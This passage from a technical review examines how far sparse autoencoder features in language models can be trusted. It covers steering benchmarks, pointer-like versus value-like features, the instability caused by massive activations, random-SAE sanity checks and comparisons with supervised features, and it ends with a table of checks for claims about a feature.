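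The researchers also used output descriptions to write test prompts for features that had seemed dead. These prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features tested, but only 9% of those from MLP layers.

Even the combined descriptions failed the output test more than a third of the time. The test also pools text from only a few open-ended prompts, such as "I think", so a passing description doesn't establish that the feature has the same effect in other contexts.

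### Steering compared with simpler methods

If features have large, predictable effects, they should be good tools for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared features with other steering methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it was zero if any rating was zero.

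Asking for the concept in the prompt scored an average of 0.894 over the four layers, compared with 0.165 for SAE features. *Difference-in-means*, which subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, also scored higher than SAE features, at 0.239.

Wu and colleagues also used labelled text, rather than the SAE features' automatic labels, to choose the feature that best detected each concept. This raised the average detection score (the area under the ROC curve, where chance is 0.5) from 0.695 to 0.917, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

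Arad and colleagues argued that the benchmark had used the wrong features, and they repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B after removing features with low output scores. The table compares their results with those of Wu and colleagues. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1 learns one direction from labelled examples.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
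| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original study | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of the gain was present before they applied the filter. The filter itself multiplied their score by 1.9 in layer 20 and by 1.2 in layer 31. The filtered scores also exclude every concept whose feature failed, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts.

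A second test counted how often the steered text contained tokens from the feature's own list. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4 with the strictest filter, while removing random features made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, since the output score selects features that promote the tokens on that list.

Later results differ on how much the output score helps. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with the tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though still less well than prompting. Removing their filter on the output score lowered performance only modestly, so careful matching on the input side can also find features that steer well. But the comparison with LoRA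 is not like-for-like, because they kept only the best matches and used different concepts with simpler labels, which also seemed to make prompting more effective.

*From Input to Output* (2026) selected features by descriptions of both their inputs and outputs. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, this method scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter, averaged over different shares of features kept, and 23.2% higher than no filter, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), adding more of the top-ranked features stopped helping after a point, because some of them had little effect or made steering worse.

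Researchers compute the output score from a single neutral prompt, so it can't show whether a feature's effect varies by context. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) found that interventions on single features in multiple-choice questions caused only sparse changes, in mixed directions. To find out why effects vary, researchers have to remove the same feature in many contexts and compare the results.

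### Values and pointers

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from programming to describe features in Gemma 2 2B. A *value-like* feature carries roughly the same information wherever it is active, as a feature for Paris would. A *pointer-like* feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever content the prompt supplies.

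They used five tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Find an earlier copy of a string of random words and repeat the word that followed it | pointer-like |
| Word Content | Find trigger words among distractors and give the label that the prompt assigned to them | pointer-like |
| PrOntoQA | Apply a rule about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin" | pointer-like |
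| Token Translation | Translate a new word after seeing examples | mixed |
| RAVEL | Name the country that a city is in | value-like |

Literal sequence copying is induction with a long prefix. Translation is a mixed case because the prompt sets the task, but the model draws the answer from what it learned in training.

The study covered three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, all trained on the residual stream after layer 12. They differ in how they keep activations sparse: one uses ReLU, one uses TopK, and one uses a Matryoshka version of TopK.

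For each of the first four tasks, the researchers built 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. They grouped these into 1,000 families, and the prompts in each family shared a template, a set of examples or a mapping. They then looked for features active at the last token in at least 90% of all prompts, and in at least 90% of the prompts within at least 90% of the families. For each combination of task and SAE, between 4 and 78 features met both conditions. All of them count as pointer-like in the results, including those from the translation task.

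A different procedure selected the value-like features. It searches for a small set of features that, when copied from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris, make the model answer "Japan" without changing its answers about other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris. The procedure selected 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the TopK SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE. These included none of the pointer-like features.

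Some pointer-like features recurred across tasks. In the TopK SAE, the set for Literal Sequence Copying contained five features and the set for Word Content contained nine, with an overlap that works out to four.

### Whether the pointer-like features matter

A feature could be active on nearly every prompt because it responds to the format, without contributing to the answer. To test this, Hoang and colleagues removed all the features selected for a task at the last token and measured the model's accuracy. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error, so that only the features changed. As controls, they removed 20 other sets of the same number of features, with similar activation frequency and strength.

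The table shows how many features the researchers removed and the accuracy afterwards, with the average for the controls in brackets. Accuracy before removal was 100% because they kept only prompts the model answered correctly.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 5: 95.7% (98.3%) | 5: 65.1% (95.7%) | 4: 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Word Content | 25: 76.5% (93.4%) | 9: 18.4% (93.6%) | 14: 19.9% (94.7%) |
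| PrOntoQA | 78: 71.3% (94.4%) | 22: 47.1% (95.7%) | 20: 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Token Translation | 27: 89.9% (98.7%) | 14: 72.9% (98.2%) | 16: 66.0% (97.5%) |

Removing the selected features hurt performance more than the average control did in all 12 cases. The clearest case was Word Content, where removing just nine TopK features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing the selected features from the ReLU SAE hardly affected copying. The researchers removed each set as a whole, so the results don't show that every feature in it matters.

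### Comparing a feature's effects across contexts

To compare effects, Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at a time and recorded the change in every token's logit:

```
removal effect = logits(SAE reconstruction without the feature)
                 − logits(full SAE reconstruction)
```

Both runs use the SAE's reconstruction, so neither includes the reconstruction error. At the SAE's layer, they differ only by a multiple of the feature's decoder vector, so the change there always has the same direction. If the effects of removing the feature point in different directions, the cause must be in the later layers or the final normalisation.

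The main test is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts. With n contexts and removal effects Δ₁ to Δₙ,

```
C = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j
```

If C is 1, the effects all point in exactly the same direction. The researchers say a feature has a single direction if C is at least 0.80.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "apple", "car" and "board". Here are invented effects for two features in three contexts each:

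| Feature | First context | Second context | Third context | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always promotes "board" | (0.2, 0, −2) | (0, 0.1, −1) | (−0.3, 0, −3) | 0.99 |
| Promotes whichever word the model should copy | (−2, 0, 0) | (0, −2, 0) | (0, 0, −2) | 0 |

The first feature has a single direction, although the size of its effect varies threefold. The second feature has no single direction, even though removing it always lowers the right answer's logit by 2.

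If a feature failed this test, the researchers checked whether its effects fell along two opposite directions, formed a few separate clusters, or varied within a small number of dimensions. They called a feature with none of these patterns *diffuse* if its effects spread over many dimensions, and said it had *no defined shape* if it met none of the definitions. They kept up to 64 contexts per feature and excluded features with fewer than eight usable contexts, which removed between 40% and 59% of the factual features.

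| Shape of the effects | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Factual, ReLU | Factual, TopK | Factual, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defined shape | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Few dimensions | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Single direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Opposite directions or clusters | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Total | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

The 239 pointer-like selections include some features more than once, because the same feature could qualify for several tasks.

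Few features in either group had effects along a single direction (1.3% of pointer-like features and 0.1% to 1.2% of factual ones). Effects that stayed within a few dimensions were much more common among factual features (14% to 36%) than among pointer-like ones (1.3%). Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France, for example, might promote other countries in one prompt and other languages in another.

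### What could make single directions look rare

The way pointer-like features were selected makes a fixed output direction unlikely. A feature had to be active on at least 90% of a set of prompts that had many different answers across the set. A feature that promotes one particular answer would be active on only a few of these prompts, so the procedure would exclude it. A feature could still be active on every prompt and always promote the same broad class of words, so the selection alone doesn't guarantee the result. But we can't infer from the result how common fixed directions are among all the features that take part in copying.

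Hoang and colleagues attribute the diffuse effects to the changing answers and describe the results as consistent with this explanation. A more direct test would group the contexts by answer. If the explanation is right, the effects should be similar in contexts with the same answer and differ between contexts with different answers.

The factual features should be a fairer test, but the selection was very broad. The 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE are about a fifth of its dictionary, and so many are unlikely to carry information about which country a city is in. Some may have no stable effect because they have little to do with the task.

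The measure is also strict. A feature with a C of 0.6 fails, even though its effects have an average cosine similarity of about 0.77 with their mean direction and would still push the output roughly the same way in most contexts.

The measure also gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, and Gemma 2 has about 256,000 of them. Suppose removing a feature always lowers the logit of "board" by 5, but also changes every other logit by about 0.05 in a pattern that is unrelated from one context to the next. The small changes have a combined squared length of 256,000 × 0.05² = 640, compared with 5² = 25 for "board". The similarity between two contexts is then about

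```
25 / (25 + 640) ≈ 0.04
```

This feature would fail the test badly, even though its effect on "board" is the same in every context and 100 times as large as its effect on any other token. Real side effects are probably more similar across contexts than in this example, because the direct path from a feature to the logits is nearly the same in each one. Still, a low C can't show that a feature fails to promote its own token.

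Very small effects could also distort the results. The researchers discarded an effect only if its length was below 10⁻¹², and the test compared directions regardless of size. For a feature that hardly affects the output, rounding errors could produce differences in direction that don't reflect how the model works. The large drops in accuracy don't rule this out, because they came from removing whole sets of features.

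Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from one layer of one model with 2 billion parameters. They also point out that a diffuse effect on the logits may start simple and spread only in later layers. Measuring the effect at each layer could show where it spreads.

### A fixed target and a changing one

The distinction helps explain why the "board" induction feature was so easy to interpret. The feature is active when "board" should come next, whatever the repeated word is, so a fixed direction in logit space can promote "board" each time. A general copying feature would be active for every repeated word, and its target would change each time. A fixed direction that promoted "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next would also promote each of them in the wrong place. Such a feature would have to work through later components, for example by helping an attention head find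 the word to copy.

This comparison is an inference. Hoang and colleagues did not study the "board" feature, which comes from a different model and from an attention SAE with only one MLP after it. Nobody has measured C for this feature. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) gives some support to the fixed-target side, since it found that ablating a feature for a single token lowered that token's logit in six language models.

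When the target changes between contexts, a better measure would follow the right answer instead of a fixed set of tokens. In the example with three words, the copying feature has a C of 0, but removing it lowers the logit of the right answer by 2 in every context. Its effect is completely consistent if it is described as "promotes the word to be copied". To test a real feature this way, a researcher could remove it in many prompts and record how much the logit of each prompt's right answer falls, compared with the logits of other words in the same prompt.

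## How far the findings depend on the sparse autoencoder

Researchers developed most of these tests on neurons and attention heads, and the tests apply to SAE features almost unchanged. A researcher can still read an SAE feature's activating examples, compare the feature with a proxy and ablate it. If subtracting the feature's contribution lowers the logit of "board", that result describes the model's behavior, whatever procedure produced the decoder vector.

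Unlike neurons, which are part of the model and the same for everyone who examines it, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are entries in a trained dictionary. The dictionary is incomplete, and another training run would produce a different one. These limitations hardly affect a claim about what one direction does on a set of prompts. They matter much more to a claim that a feature is among the most important in its layer, or that it is one of the model's own units.

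### Important features that do not recur

The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random numbers its training starts from. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a 2025 comparison of SAEs for Llama 3 8B in which two runs on the same data shared only about 30% of their features. In several models, Delisle and Tan found that the features that matter most to the model were the least stable from run to run.

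Researchers trained TopK sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of ten models, usually five per model with different random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one from another run. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when each was set to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. Four other models gave similar results.

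The cause is *massive activations*, extremely large values that a transformer produces in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first. These tokens receive a lot of attention almost regardless of the text. The values are so large that the *first principal component*, the direction along which activations vary most, accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. An SAE has to reconstruct this component and can do so in many ways.

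Suppose the component is (10, 0, 0). One feature with the decoder vector (1, 0, 0) can rebuild it with an activation of 10. Two features with the vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) can also rebuild it, with activations of about 8.33 each, because their parts along the second axis cancel. Another training run might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Both pairs rebuild the component perfectly, but each vector in one pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with each vector in the other.

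Ablation makes such features look very important:

| Feature removed | Error along the main direction | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| The single aligned feature | 10 | 0 |
| One feature of a pair | 5 | 6.7 |
| Both features of a pair | 10 | 0 |

When the sideways parts of two features cancel each other, removing one feature leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled. This adds a large signal that was not in the original activation. The rise in loss mostly measures the harm from this signal rather than the loss of the information that the removed feature carried.

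Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each top feature's contribution that lies outside the main direction. In four models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. They call the features that jointly rebuild the main component *tiles*. Tiles made up about 1% of each dictionary but accounted for 2 to 66 times that share of the total ablation effect. At most 2.6% of them recurred in another run.

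The replacement value also matters here. When the researchers replaced a feature's activations in GPT-2 with other positive values from that feature's normal range, instead of with zero, 83% of the top 50 recurred. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% did.

A more reliable remedy is to subtract the first principal component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, it works about as well to exclude every feature whose squared cosine similarity with the main direction is at least 0.01. In GPT-2, the features that then rank highest have much smaller effects, raising the loss by 0.013 on average instead of 0.097.

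The corrected ranking also gave better features for changing the models' behaviour, although most attempts still failed. The researchers picked five of the top 50 features and patched them to switch the model between "is" and "are". Leaving the aligned features out of the ranking raised the success rate from 0% to 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Neither remedy makes the whole dictionary stable. With the main component removed, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred. The problem doesn't arise everywhere. In the two Gemma 2 models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred without either remedy, and ReLU SAEs with the usual penalty on the sum of activations reached 95% to 100% in every model. That penalty is smaller for the single feature in the example above, which needs a total activation of only 10, than for the pair, which needs 16.7.

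Even so, a feature that recurs may not carry content. Adding such a penalty to the GPT-2 TopK SAEs raised sharing among the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%, but 73% of these features were still partly aligned with the main direction. The runs had apparently divided up the main component in the same way. Conversely, unstable features may still describe something real. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 study which found that the spaces spanned by groups of features mostly recur, even when the individual features don't.

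Massive activations also inflate the share of variance explained, the usual measure of reconstruction quality. The SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but about 99.9% of the variance lies along the main direction, and they missed 33% of the rest. Public SAEs are mostly less affected. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share is typically about twice as large outside the main direction as overall, and in the SAEs of Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI the two shares are almost equal.

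All these SAEs read the residual stream, so the figures may not apply to the "board" feature, which comes from an attention SAE. But that feature comes from a single training run, unlike the "and" features in the indirect-object task.

### SAEs with random parts

Standard tests don't reliably distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones, so researchers can't use them to keep only the good ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs with random parts came close to ordinary ones on automatic interpretability and also did well on other tests. The table shows the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing is the accuracy of detecting a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single best feature (chance is 0.5). Causal editing measures how cleanly exchanging features changes one fact about a city, as in the earlier example of Paris and Tokyo.

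| Part that stays random | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder vectors stay near their starting directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder vectors are fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder vectors are fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline comparison uses the best control for each measure, and no single control matches the ordinary SAE on all of them. The control with fixed decoder vectors is nearly as good at probing but much worse at editing. The high interpretability scores also don't extend to the control with fixed encoder vectors, where only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Across three layers in two models, ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

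The best-performing control is also less random than it sounds. Its decoder vectors must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, but each can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows at most 0.31, and the scores then fell only to 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing. SAEs whose decoder vectors can't have moved far can therefore still score highly on these tests.

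The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds two qualifications. Every control still trains some of its parts, such as the thresholds and whichever set of vectors is free to change. The editing comparison is informative only at layer 12 of Gemma, because the ordinary SAEs and the controls all scored around 0.5 at the other two sites.

Training the SAE on a random *transformer* is a different control, and there the gap can be large. In an example from the survey, the features of SAEs trained on a chess-move prediction model reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on an untrained copy of the model. Simple probes scored 0.98, so the SAEs captured information about the board, but not all of it.

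*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that the evaluation methods are inadequate, not that SAEs are useless. For someone studying a single feature, a clear description and a successful edit are therefore weak evidence that training discovered the feature's direction, though the feature may still behave exactly as the tests showed.

### Matching directions that never fire

With artificial data, researchers know the true features and can check whether an SAE's directions match them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes an experiment with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some of them much more common than others. SAEs of the right size and sparsity explained about 71% of the variance. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, while TopK recovered 43%. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real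 activations, where its random controls again did nearly as well.

"Recovered" here means that some decoder vector points in nearly the right direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* examines whether such a match also works causally. It uses a toy network that represents 22 known features in eight dimensions, and tests the closest match to each feature in a good TopK SAE and in a deliberately poor one.

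In the first run, the matched SAE feature never fired for 17 of the 22 known features in the poor SAE. The audit's headline figure of 77% comes from this count, but only one of the 17 had reached the bar for recovery, a cosine similarity of 0.90. A repeat with stricter control over randomness gives a fairer picture:

| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Known features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
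| Recovered, but the SAE feature never fires | 2 | 3 |

The five failures had some of the highest similarities, from 0.986 to 0.9998. In each case, the toy network had stored two features as opposite directions on one line, and the SAE had learned a single decoder vector for both. Because of the ReLU, the SAE feature fired for only one of the two. The audit ignored the sign of the similarity, so it counted both as recovered. If it had kept the sign, the failures would have had similarities close to −1.

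Ablating these SAE features had no effect on the known feature they had missed, because they were already off. But steering them in the negative direction changed the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs. A feature can therefore be effective for producing a concept even when it is useless for detecting it, so researchers need to test the two uses separately.

The audit also covers a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, using directions for 83 concepts estimated from example prompts. Only seven concepts had a match of at least 0.5. One of those seven features never fired, but seven is too few to estimate a rate. One decoder vector was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. A closest match always exists, so finding one is not evidence that the SAE has a feature for the concept.

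### How often a feature fires and how much it matters

Dictionaries are large, and it would save a lot of computation if the features that fire most often were also the ones that matter most. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared the two in 20 SAEs of four types. Over all 20, the rank correlation between how often a feature fires and whether it counts as causally important was only 0.24, and its sign depended on the type of SAE:

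| Type of SAE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| TopK | +0.74 |
| ReLU, gated and p-annealed | −0.70 to −0.10 |

In the second group, which differ in how they enforce sparsity, rare features were more likely to be important. Sarkar and Deka attribute the TopK result to TopK's selection rule, which ties how often a feature fires to how strongly it activates. With the other types, a researcher who discarded rare features would tend to discard important ones. This matters for research on induction, where a feature for a single token is bound to be rare.

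"Important" here means a high score from attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching. On Gemma 2 2B, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the effects of actual patching, but only 0.36 with the effects of zero ablation. Ranking the features by ablation could therefore lead to a different conclusion about frequency.

The score also depends on the SAE's encoder. When Sarkar and Deka replaced a trained encoder with a random one, the number of features above their threshold rose from 328 to 3,040, because nearly every feature fired. A feature can evidently pass the threshold just by being active and having a decoder vector that affects the output. On toy data with 50 known causal directions, their SAEs recovered none, even when a similarity of 0.3 was enough to count as a match.

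Wider dictionaries raise a similar problem, because the measured growth in causally important features depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. When the number of features in the SAE grew 64-fold, the number that fired grew 15.6-fold and the number above the threshold grew only 4.35-fold, which looks like a limit on how many causally important features there are to find. With a threshold one tenth as high, the number above it grew 21-fold, faster than the number that fired.

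### Comparison with features made from labels

On a task with known variables, researchers can make features directly from labelled prompts and use them as a standard. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. They labelled each prompt with the name that occurs once, the name that repeats, and which of the two comes first. The feature for a value, such as "the repeated name is John", is

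```
average activation on prompts with that value − average activation on all prompts
```

To change John to Paul in an activation, researchers subtracted John's feature and added Paul's. For comparison, they replaced the activation with the real one from a prompt that contains Paul. With these *supervised features*, the edited model predicted the same next token as it did with the real activation in more than 80% of cases at every stage of the circuit they tested.

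To test an SAE, researchers searched for a few features to remove or add that would bring the activation as close as possible to a target activation. The search ignores what the features seem to mean, so an SAE can pass even if it divides up the task in an unfamiliar way. With SAEs trained only on prompts from the task, editing two to six features could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that occurs once. With SAEs trained on ordinary web text, the edits often required 32 or more features, and some replaced nearly the whole reconstruction of the activation.

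Makelov and colleagues also tried SAEs with fixed random decoder vectors. These did much worse than the ordinary SAEs trained on the task, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites this result as evidence that some tests can detect learned directions. But the SAEs with random decoders did about as well as the SAEs trained on web text, the kind researchers normally use.

One reason for the gap is what the researchers call *feature occlusion*. At one attention head, both names affected the output about equally, but the SAEs learned many features for the name that occurs once, which had slightly larger vectors, and few for the repeated name. When the researchers shrank the larger vectors, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated name. So a model may represent and use a concept even if an SAE has no feature for it.

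The SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two values, into many features with no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues note that they did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so more carefully tuned ones might do better.

Supervised features can represent only what someone thought to label. For example, a supervised feature for the order of the names would not have revealed the role of "and", which Kissane and colleagues discovered by looking at SAE features.

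Later results on the task disagree. In a similar test in *SAGE* (2024), which used SAEs trained on the residual stream, supervised edits succeeded more than 90% of the time, but changing even 16 SAE features had no significant effect on how the model handled the repeated name or the order. But Makelov reported in a 2024 workshop paper, cited in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), that SAEs match supervised features for steering on this task.

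*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to a benchmark with four tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One section of the benchmark tests how well a method isolates a variable inside an activation, so that replacing only the isolated part has the effect the variable should have. *Distributed alignment search*, a supervised method that learns the relevant directions from examples, did best. SAE features did no better than the individual entries of the activation vector.

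Some of the SAEs' weakness may come not just from the lack of labels but from the assumption that each variable has one fixed direction throughout the model's activations. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that learns without labels and divides activations into local regions, each with its own directions. It did better on this benchmark than the other unsupervised methods and often came close to distributed alignment search. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear components also brought large improvements in a competition on the same benchmark.

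### Checks for a claim about an SAE feature

The checks a feature needs depend on the claim. Ablation with matched controls is enough to support the claim that a direction promotes "board" on certain prompts, but the claims below need further checks.

| Claim | Check | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is one of the model's own units | Look for it in a separately trained SAE | Only about 30% of features recurred in Llama 3 8B |
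| It is among the most important in its layer | Measure its alignment with the first principal component, and repeat the ablation with another normal value in place of zero | Tiles rank highly because removing one breaks a cancellation |
| The SAE captures nearly all of the activation | Measure the error outside the main direction | An SAE explained 99.96% of the variance but missed a third of the rest |
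| A high score shows that training found the feature | Score an SAE with random parts on the same layer and task | Such SAEs came close on interpretability and probing |
| It detects a known concept | Keep the sign of the match, and check that the feature fires when the concept is present | Near-perfect matches never fired |
| It can be ignored because it is rare | Ablate it on text where it fires | Rare features were more likely to be important in three types of SAE |
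| The model doesn't represent a concept, because the SAE has no feature for it | Build a feature from labelled prompts and test its effect | SAEs missed most of the repeated names, although the model used them |
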